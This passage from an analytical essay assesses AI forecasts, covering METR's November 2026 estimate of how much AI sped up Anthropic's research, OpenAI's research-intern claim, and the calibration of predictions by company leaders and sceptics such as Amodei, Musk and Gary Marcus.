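Revenue is also an imperfect measure of usefulness. Patel has remarked that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI suggested that revenue might be a counterexample. Revenue shows that customers want AI, but customers can misjudge how much it helps them. The developers in METR's first trial, for example, mistakenly thought AI tools saved them a fifth of their time, and would presumably have paid for them.

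### From faster researchers to faster progress

In forecasts about AI research, it is easy to confuse how much faster AI makes researchers and engineers work with how much faster their company's models improve as a result. The second speedup is normally much smaller, because experiments also need computing power, and researchers who work twice as fast do not get twice as many chips.

After Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity uplift in April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimated that AI progress would be about 1.75 times as fast if AI helped as much as having every employee do everything four times as fast. The author thought such a large effect was very unlikely, but would have cut the expected wait for an automated coder from four years to about 1.3 years if it had turned out to be real.

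A simple formula that fits this estimate is

Speedup of progress = (speedup of employees)^0.4

The exponent comes from a single estimate, so the formula is only good for rough comparisons.

| Speedup of employees | Speedup of progress |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 1.75 |
| 12 | 2.7 |

By this formula, Greenblatt's forecast of 1.15 to 1.3 times faster progress in 2026 meant that AI would make employees about 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast.

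Thomas Kwa of METR made a higher estimate in July. Anthropic had reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as they did between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) put that figure into several standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled the researchers' output. He assumed that the new code was as good as the old and no more verbose. Some of his colleagues disagreed, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

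### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published a much more direct assessment on 5 November 2026. Its staff had worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They interviewed about 15 key employees and saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training and computing power, and internal surveys.

In the main published measurement, METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare how fast Anthropic's models improved before and after October 2025. Their scores rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

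The result depends on what METR included. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR's overall range is 1.3 to 3.

After the jump at Claude Mythos Preview, scores kept rising quickly with three newer models that Anthropic had not released. Zvi points out that someone who looked only at the public models could see that one jump and otherwise unchanged growth.

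The philosopher Toby Ord still thinks a jump explains part of the result. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, he argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually gives a one-time gain. After allowing for this, he estimates that progress was about 1.4 times as fast as before. For the figure to fall from 1.9 to 1.4, the one-time gain would have to be worth about half a year of Anthropic's earlier progress. This matters for forecasts because a one-time gain will not be repeated the following year. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the test scores were the main part of the evidence Anthropic allowed METR to publish, but not METR's main reason for its conclusion.

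METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. Rodriguez explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have contributed at first, but METR did not think they could explain why it lasted. The acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code for hours without help. Researchers also told METR that AI had changed their work, for instance by letting them try many more ideas.

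METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, or 0.72 of the extra 0.9. AI alone would therefore have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, a figure Lifland and colleagues also calculated. The top of Greenblatt's range was 1.3. By the formula above, a 1.7-fold speedup means that AI made employees nearly four times as fast, which the Redwood Research post had called very unlikely in April.

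The employees gave a much higher number in informal polls on Slack, where those using the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. This was twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought, and because speeding up employees does not speed up the whole company equally. If progress responds to labour as Redwood Research estimated, a 12-fold increase in productivity should have made progress about 2.7 times as fast. The employees probably exaggerated their gains, as the developers in METR's trial had, but by much more.

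METR also listed reasons why its estimate could be wrong. Anthropic's index, like Epoch AI's, relies mainly on easily checked tasks, so other work may have sped up less. Anthropic's earlier growth may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent growth look more impressive. But the index may understate progress, because scores on mathematics tests had not risen much faster than before even though AI systems had begun to solve problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades.

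### What the public can check

Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence from METR's roughly 100-page report. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information except METR's conclusions about risk, and METR could disclose which conclusions depended on the redacted material.

Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company redacted details of what was driving the speedup because they were commercially sensitive and because publishing them could help other companies speed up too, which would increase the risks that worried METR (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The second reason is serious, but an outsider cannot judge whether it applies to each missing passage.

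The redactions weaken some conclusions more than others. Outsiders can partly check the growth in test scores from public data. According to Rodriguez, the economist Karthik Tadepalli did so because he expected to cast doubt on METR's result, but he ended up convinced by it. The 80% figure is much harder to check, since it depends on METR's interpretation of records that the public cannot see. Researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit the evidence together. Anthropic had also refused a small number of METR's requests for data.

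Critics have questioned whether METR can be independent when it relies on Anthropic's cooperation. Mother Jones reported that one of the report's co-authors declined a job offer from Anthropic received during the project. METR has since changed its rules so that anyone in that position would have to withdraw. It accepts no payment from AI companies, though some of its staff have close friends who work at them. These ties are a reason for caution, but METR has criticised Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey whose questions were too coarse.

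### Anthropic's and OpenAI's own figures

Anthropic had published several estimates of its own before METR's report came out.

| Source | Speed of progress compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August 2026 | Less than 2 |
| METR's calculation from Anthropic's private figures | 1.97 |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | At least 1.5 |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 |
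| METR's assessment, November 2026 | 1.9 |

METR's 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 for Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer unreleased models. The August statement was true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it gave readers little idea how close the two numbers were. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

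A twofold speedup matters because Anthropic has promised stronger security and closer monitoring of its AI development once AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Cotra thought that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. Whether it had depends partly on whether the threshold counts all progress or only the speedup due to AI. Total progress was close to twice as fast, but METR's central estimates put the effect of AI alone at a factor of about 1.7.

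Accounts of what Anthropic told investors differ. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes an amended filing in which Anthropic said it might soon reach the threshold but had not found that any current model exceeded it. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic said in its latest filing that it has crossed the threshold, judging by its current pace and what it expects from its next models. If Rodriguez is right, Anthropic now largely agrees with METR, although both rely on much the same private data.

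OpenAI's figures are weaker evidence of a general acceleration. In November it published a more detailed study of its own research and found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress, on a measure similar to METR's, according to Mother Jones. Its researchers still found AI very valuable, and many employees used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of AI a day.

OpenAI also had excellent coding agents, so it should have seen a larger effect if such agents were enough to double the pace of progress. Anthropic may have used its agents better, or part of its acceleration may have come from catching up with its rivals. METR mentioned catching up as a possible reason why Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when compared with other companies' models.

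Greenblatt considers his forecast seriously wrong, and for Anthropic it probably was. But the bottom of METR's range, 1.3, is the top of his, and OpenAI's small increase may fit his forecast well. AI is therefore more likely to have sped up research at Anthropic than to have doubled the pace of the whole industry.

### Employment and GDP

Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on employment or GDP by October 2026, even though AI companies' revenue grew much faster than most people expected.

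AI companies started so small that their revenue could grow very quickly without much effect on the economy. Anthropic's annualised revenue of $67 billion is about 0.2% of United States GDP, which is around $30 trillion, and some of its customers are in other countries. AI may be worth several times what its users pay for it, but five times Anthropic's revenue would still be about 1% of GDP.

The effect on employment should also be hard to see so far. AI assisted with about 5.7% of work in the United States at the end of 2025. If it saved a fifth of the time on that work, the total saving would be about 1.1% of all working time, spread over the three years since ChatGPT came out. Productivity can change by more than that in an ordinary year. Employers might also use the saved time to get more done instead of cutting jobs.

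The forecasters deserve only modest credit for getting this right, because total employment and GDP usually change slowly, so a forecast of no large effect would have been right in most years. The result is also weak evidence about whose timelines are better. People who expect AGI within a few years and people who expect it decades from now could both predict no large economic effect in 2026, and many of them did.

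## Predictions by company leaders and sceptics

Company leaders and well-known sceptics make the AI predictions that most people hear about. They usually make them in interviews, essays and posts, where nobody asks for a probability or agrees in advance how to judge the outcome. A fair comparison has to judge both groups by what they said, the date they set and how sure they claimed to be.

### Deadlines that have passed

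On 10 March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he thought the world would be three to six months from a point "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code". He said AI might be writing essentially all of it within 12 months (transcript, Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025).

The 90% forecast was therefore due to come true by September 2025 at the latest. Amodei gave no probability for it. At the same event, he said he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident in a longer-range forecast that within two to four years models would be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields and able to do any job that people do remotely.

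He also didn't say whose code he meant. If he meant all the code in the world, he was clearly wrong, and AI Forecast Ledger's website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts the forecast as missed. If he meant Anthropic's own code, he was closer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put Claude's share of the code the company merged in May 2026, 14 months after his statement, at over 80%, apparently still short of 90%.

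Even if Amodei's forecast had been correct, programmers' work would have sped up less than the forecast seems to imply. He said that programmers would still have to decide what a program should do, design it as a whole and judge whether it was secure. If writing code takes up 30% of a programmer's time and AI does 90% of the writing instantly, she saves 27% of her time and works about 1.4 times as fast.

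Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, posted in March 2024 that AI "will probably be smarter than any single human next year" (Inquirer, *Elon Musk*, 2024). A month later he told the fund manager Nicolai Tangen that his guess was around the end of 2025 (Morris, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, 2024). "Probably" implies a chance above 50%. Musk offered no test of whether an AI is smarter than any one human, but in December 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 still failed about a fifth of the software tasks that took professionals 27 minutes. His prediction was wrong on any ordinary reading, and by mid-2026 he was predicting the end of that year.

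The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of generative AI, offered Musk a bet at the time. An investor then offered to raise the stake, as Marcus described in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI by the end of 2025* (2024). To agree on terms, Musk would have had to say what would count as success.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was more careful. He wrote in *Reflections* (Altman, 2025) that during 2025 "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and make a real difference to what companies produce. The AI Forecast Ledger also grades this prediction as missed, but "may" is compatible with almost any probability. If Altman meant a 30% chance, he thought this would probably not happen.

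Newport writes in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that Kevin Weil, OpenAI's product chief, had expected ChatGPT to start doing tasks such as filling in paperwork and booking hotel rooms. OpenAI released an agent of that kind in July 2025, but few people used it. Coding agents did find paying users that year. The first good evidence that agents had materially changed a company's output was METR's report on Anthropic in November 2026.

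A few weeks after *Reflections*, Altman wrote in *Three Observations* that agents would be like junior colleagues who need a lot of supervision, and that life would "go on mostly the same in the short run". He was right about both, but the AI Forecast Ledger lists neither prediction. Websites that collect only the boldest claims make company leaders look worse at forecasting than a random sample of their predictions would.

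### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and "a true automated AI researcher by March of 2028". He added, "We may totally fail at this goal" (post reproduced in Kellogg (2025), *Bluesky Thread*). When chief scientist Jakub Pachocki stated the same dates, The Information treated them as a prediction. A goal is weaker than a prediction, because a company can sensibly aim for something it has only a 30% chance of achieving.

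On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as AI that does clearly specified research tasks while people direct it, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. Altman's post had not defined the term.

The definition doesn't include a required success rate, which matters a great deal here. METR's formula, fitted to OpenAI's success rates for October 2026, implies that OpenAI's agents would complete about 17% of tasks that take a person three eight-hour days. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the tasks that OpenAI measured, so the true figure could be quite different, but it suggests that the agents can do some tasks of that length and fail at most of them. People also stepped in at least once in over half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully in the six months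 before the announcement.

OpenAI's claim is fair on its own terms, because human interns also fail and need help. Its researchers delegate a lot of work to agents. In mid-August, agents in the research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, whereas before June they had worked less in total than the humans. High-level planning was still only a tiny part of the agents' output.

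But OpenAI set and defined the goal, and also judged the result. An outsider who had given the goal a 40% chance in October 2025 could not independently score that forecast. OpenAI could avoid the same problem with the March 2028 target by publishing the tasks and the required success rate now.

### Todd's rule for executives

Todd suggests correcting for company leaders' optimism by assuming that whatever they promise in six months will take between six and 18 months. A reader who made this assumption would have done "pretty well" over the past year and a half. For longer deadlines, the same rule would mean multiplying the promised wait by between one and three.

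| Prediction | Promised wait | Latest date under the rule | Result by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | 3 to 6 months | September 2026 | Over 80% at Anthropic after 14 months |
| Amodei: AI writes essentially all code | 12 months | March 2028 | Not yet |
| Altman: agents change companies' output | Up to 12 months | January 2028 | Probably true of Anthropic |
| OpenAI: research intern | 11 months | July 2028 | Met after 10 months, by OpenAI's measure |
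| Musk: AI smarter than any one human | 21 months | Mid-2029 | Not yet |

The table is consistent with the rule but is a weak test of it. Amodei's 90% forecast is the only one whose period has ended. If the forecast applies to the world's code, the rule failed, and if it applies to Anthropic's, the result depends on how much Claude's share of that code grew between May and September 2026. The other forecasts have either come true on a generous reading or still have more than a year to run. Todd also formed the rule by looking back over the same period, so the cases he drew it from can't confirm it.

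The rule is much less useful for distant dates. Amodei's forecast of two to four years for AI as capable as Nobel Prize winners would become two to 12 years, or March 2027 to March 2037. Most sceptics could accept some date in that range. VentureBeat's *OpenAI begins 2025 with massive hype for AGI superintelligence* (2025) quotes Altman's remark that AGI would "probably" arrive during the current presidential term. The rule would extend the window for that forecast from four years to 12.

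In a 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei said the underlying technology had improved about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there", though he might not have predicted the specific direction of code. An error of a year or two matters little for a forecast about the end of the decade, but it is enough to make a forecast about the next six months wrong.

### Aschenbrenner's essay

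*Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, is one of the most detailed optimistic forecasts. It called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", using AGI to mean models that can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. It also made many smaller predictions, which reviewers have revisited several times.

| Prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Effective compute grows about tenfold a year | Roughly right, according to Nathan Delisle's audit in June 2025 |
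| Investment in AI grows extremely fast | It grew even faster |
| Models outpace college graduates by 2025 or 2026 | Strong scores on tests of office work, less evidence from whole jobs |
| AI revenue reaches about $100 billion a year | At most $60 billion in March 2026, according to Jamie Harris, and about $100 billion by July |
| Open-source models fade | Leading Chinese ones were three to six months behind the best models |
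| AI can do an AI researcher's work by 2027 | Open |
| The US government starts an AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Open |

He was right about open-source models if he meant only that the very best models would stay private. But he argued that the United States could turn secret algorithms into a lasting lead by guarding its laboratories better. That argument depends on open-source models falling much more than a few months behind, so it is fairer to judge him on that stricter prediction.

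The grade in the revenue row quickly went out of date. In March, Harris reasonably judged that revenue was well behind the essay's figure. Four months later, by Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together had roughly reached it.

Aschenbrenner did best on computing power and investment, which he forecast mainly by extending trends. Those successes are little evidence for or against his central claim, that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible". That date looked early for most of the period since he wrote, but it is close to the dates that the AI Futures Project gave in November 2026. His claim will be hard to score whether or not AGI arrives by then, because "strikingly plausible" could mean 20% or 60%. If 2027 ends without AGI, a 20% forecast would get a Brier score of 0.04 and a 60% forecast would get 0.36.

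### Marcus's predictions for 2025 and 2026

In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus (2025) made 17 forecasts with high confidence, six with medium and two with low. Grading forecasts by confidence is better practice than most company leaders follow, though he gave no percentages. That December, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he judged that 16 of the 17 high-confidence forecasts had come true.

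Sixteen out of 17 is an excellent hit rate, but it doesn't show that he was well calibrated, because nobody knows what probability "high confidence" meant. If it meant 90%, a calibrated forecaster would get 16 or more right about half the time, and if it meant 80%, 12% of the time. If it meant 99%, a calibrated forecaster would get 16 or fewer right 16% of the time. His result is compatible with all three probabilities, even if the 17 predictions were independent.

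Most of the predictions were also easy. Nine of the 17 were predictions that something would "continue", such as hallucinations, copyright lawsuits or light regulation in the United States. Another five were that some large change would not happen within the year, such as AGI, a household robot as capable as Rosie in *The Jetsons*, or AI replacing a tenth of the workforce. Someone with no knowledge of AI who assumed that most things would stay the same for a year would have scored about as well.

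Marcus's prediction of "no AGI this year" is the clearest example. In October 2025 the forecasters in Metaculus' *Gary Marcus's AI Forecasts* gave AGI a 4% chance of arriving that year. If Marcus gave it 1%, a reader who had trusted him and the forecasters equally should have favoured him by only 51 to 49 once the year ended without AGI. If Musk's "probably" meant 60%, a reader who had trusted Marcus and Musk equally should have favoured Marcus by 71 to 29. The prediction therefore deserves credit as a reply to Musk, but almost none compared with everyone else's forecasts.

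He also forecast that agents would be "endlessly hyped" but unreliable outside very narrow uses. He was broadly right about 2025, but *AI 2027* also predicted unreliable assistants that year, followed by superhuman coders in 2027, so this success doesn't help anyone choose between the two views either.

Marcus's riskier predictions, which are not included in the count of 16 out of 17, did worse. With medium confidence, he wrote that 2025 "could well be" the year when the valuations of major AI companies started to fall, but OpenAI's rose from $300 billion in April to $500 billion in October. With low confidence, he suggested that there might be no "GPT-5 level" model all year, meaning one generally agreed to be a huge leap. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, and Marcus called it underwhelming. In October, however, the Metaculus crowd gave a 75% chance that the community would judge some model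 to have reached that level by the end of the year.

Marcus has repeatedly underestimated investors' enthusiasm for AI companies. In his review of 2024 he admitted he had been "flat out wrong" to doubt that OpenAI would raise another large round. The following year he expected valuations to fall. In December 2025 he predicted that people would remember 2025 as the peak of the bubble, but by the next spring OpenAI's valuation was approaching $1 trillion. He had allowed that valuations might rise before they fell, so he could still be right, but this also means that no result before a crash could disprove his prediction.

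His other forecasts for 2026 include no AGI that year or the next, household robots that appear in demonstrations but rarely in homes, and a growing political backlash. He also expected these forecasts to be less accurate than the previous year's because research had become more varied. In September 2026 he disputed the claim that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, according to the Spanish newspaper Expansión. Few people had needed to argue about such a claim a year earlier. The dispute shows why a forecast of "no AGI" needs an agreed test.

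### The bet with Miles Brundage

On 30 December 2024, Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the bet's ten tasks. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight.

Seven of the tasks are roughly at the level of a competent adult or professional:

- Follow the plot of a new film and know when to laugh.
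- Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text.
- Write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts.
- Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
- Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
- Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description.
- Convert mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

The other three tasks require Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries, all with little or no human involvement. Brundage loses if AI fails more than two tasks, so he needs it to complete at least one of these three. If each of the seven had a 90% chance of success and each of these three had a 40% chance, all independent, he would win only about 51% of the time.

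The stakes suggest that Brundage was far more confident. If he loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Those odds favour Brundage only if his chance of winning is above 10 in 11, or about 91%. Readers can infer much less about Marcus, who should accept the bet if he thinks Brundage's chance is anywhere below that, and both men warn against inferring Marcus's beliefs from the odds. Money is also a weak incentive, because each has promised to donate his full amount to charity even if he wins.

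In January 2025, 54 Metaculus users gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning in *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, and by October the figure was 85.5%. If Marcus wins, someone who gave Brundage a 91% chance will have a Brier score of 0.83, compared with 0.03 for the Metaculus users in January.

The bet remains open, and the judges may take months after the end of 2027 to decide it. They have to rule on whether each task is feasible at modest cost, roughly $1 million of computing power and ten weeks of a person's work, even if nobody has tried it. This prevents Marcus from winning merely because no company tried a task such as writing an obituary. But much depends on the judges' opinion, both about what is feasible and about whether a screenplay deserves an Oscar.

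### Schmidt's forecast about mathematics

Sceptics' most serious recent error about AI's abilities concerns mathematics. According to Todd, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict, in July 2025, the advances of the following year. Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". By October 2026 AI had apparently solved the Navier–Stokes problem and hundreds of other open problems.

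Other mathematicians have not yet confirmed most of these results, and Todd expects the formal checking of the Navier–Stokes proof to take years. Marcus's use of the word "fantasy" would be justified only if nearly all of the hundreds of proofs turned out to be wrong.

According to Todd, the researchers in AI Impacts' survey of December 2024 also expected a much later date, with a median of about 2054 for solving an unsolved problem of this kind. Schmidt was right and the median forecast of more than a thousand specialists was wrong, but one success doesn't show that he is a good forecaster. If 50 public figures make bold guesses about different fields, one or two will probably be right by luck.

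### Claims about how AI works

Sceptics often predict what AI will fail at and explain why. The explanation may stay in dispute for decades, even if the prediction is proved right or wrong within a year.

In 2022 Scott Alexander noted that newer models quickly fixed most of the flaws on Gary Marcus's lists. In a reply that Alexander quotes in *Somewhat contra Marcus on AI scaling*, Marcus accepted that newer models were more likely to get any given example right, but saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away. In early 2025 *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* made much the same complaint as Alexander about a new list of failures.

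Marcus's lists were therefore poor forecasts of what the next model would get wrong. His explanation could still be correct, since a system that lacks some general ability can learn each published example separately. But every fixed flaw should reduce confidence in that explanation somewhat. If a critic thinks a flaw has an 80% chance of lasting when his theory is right and a 30% chance when it is wrong, then someone who gave the theory a 50% chance should lower that to about 22% once the flaw is fixed.

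Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, makes the broader claim that language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). This claim will be hard to judge because current systems also learn by trial and error, run programs and check their own work, which makes it unclear what still counts as a language model. If one of these systems reaches human level, LeCun's critics will say he was wrong, and he could reply that it succeeded because of the additions.

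LeCun's dates differ less from the industry's than this disagreement suggests. The AI Forecast Ledger records him as expecting human-level AI in about a decade, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, as expecting AGI in five to ten years. It is too early to judge either forecast.

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding members, said in October 2025 that agents would take about a decade to work properly, or until around 2035. Whether they already "work" depends on the standard. A programmer who checks an agent's output may find it indispensable, but OpenAI's own agents fail more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. As with OpenAI's intern, testing Karpathy's forecast requires specifying a success rate.

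### Claims about the economy

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations adapt to new technology slowly. Neither GDP nor employment had changed much by October 2026, which fits their argument but also fits short timelines. AI companies' revenue and the share of work done with AI both grew faster than most forecasters expected, which is mild evidence against slow adoption. But buying a tool takes much less time than reorganising a business around it, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mostly about reorganisation.

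Forecasts about a market crash are easier to settle. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus) agreed on conditions that anyone can check, and both gave a probability. One condition for a crash is that Nvidia's data-centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026. Fortune reported that it was $89 billion in the quarter to July 2026.

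Remmelt gave himself about a 25% chance of winning, and his opponent gave him about 4%. If no crash occurs, their Brier scores will be about 0.06 and 0.002, and a reader who had trusted them equally should then favour the opponent by 56 to 44. Remmelt expected to lose, so losing would not show that his 25% was unreasonable. Few famous predictions about AI can be scored this precisely.

### Hit rates and calibration

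Nobody can measure the calibration of Amodei, Altman or Musk, because each has had only a few dated predictions come due, mostly without probabilities. Gary Marcus has made far more predictions. In *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, davegoldblatt reports that an analysis found 2,218 testable claims in Marcus's posts from 2022 to 2026. Many of those claims probably repeat a few ideas about reliability and profits, and the share that were correct is a hit rate, which doesn't measure calibration.

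Graders also change the claims they grade. The AI Forecast Ledger counts one success and four failures among its settled predictions. One of the failures is Geoffrey Hinton's remark in 2016 that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years. The Ledger scores it by the number of radiologists, which grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That growth shows that Hinton was wrong to advise people to stop training as radiologists, but not how well AI read scans in 2021. The one success was Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. A person can take such a bet while considering the event improbable, as long as he thinks it likelier than his opponent does.

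The State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 of its 69 predictions made between 2018 and 2025 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. An investor publishes the report every year with about ten predictions for the next 12 months, and the following edition grades them.

| | Graded | Fully right | With half credit for partial hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of AI Report, 2018 to 2025 | 69 | 48% | 57% |
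| State of AI Report, 2025 only | 10 | 20% | 45% |
| Marcus, high confidence, 2025 | 17 | 94% | – |

These figures don't mean that Marcus forecasts twice as well as the State of AI Report, because the report tries to predict unusual events, such as a particular acquisition collapsing or a particular benchmark being beaten. It notes, "Predicting that nothing unusual happens would score well and say nothing." A forecaster who always expected no change would have done very well on Marcus's questions and badly on the report's.

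Whether a 48% hit rate reflects good calibration depends on how likely the report's writers privately thought each prediction was. If they gave each about a 50% chance, they were almost perfectly calibrated, and if they gave each 80%, they were badly overconfident. They grade themselves and have an interest in looking perceptive, so the partial hits, which make up half of the 2025 predictions, deserve the most suspicion, as they advise in the report. They publish a reason for every verdict, so readers can dispute it.

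By July 2026, counting half credit, the report's predictions had been most accurate on what companies would do (75%) and least accurate on geopolitics and investment (38% each). It had made only four predictions about investment, too few to tell whether an investor predicts that subject better than others.

The report attributes many of its misses to timing. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become part of the US-China trade war. It recorded a miss a year later, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. Its 2023 prediction that somebody would spend over $1 billion training a single model also came true too late to count. Amodei's forecast about code may also have missed only on timing, but he chose the six-month deadline himself.
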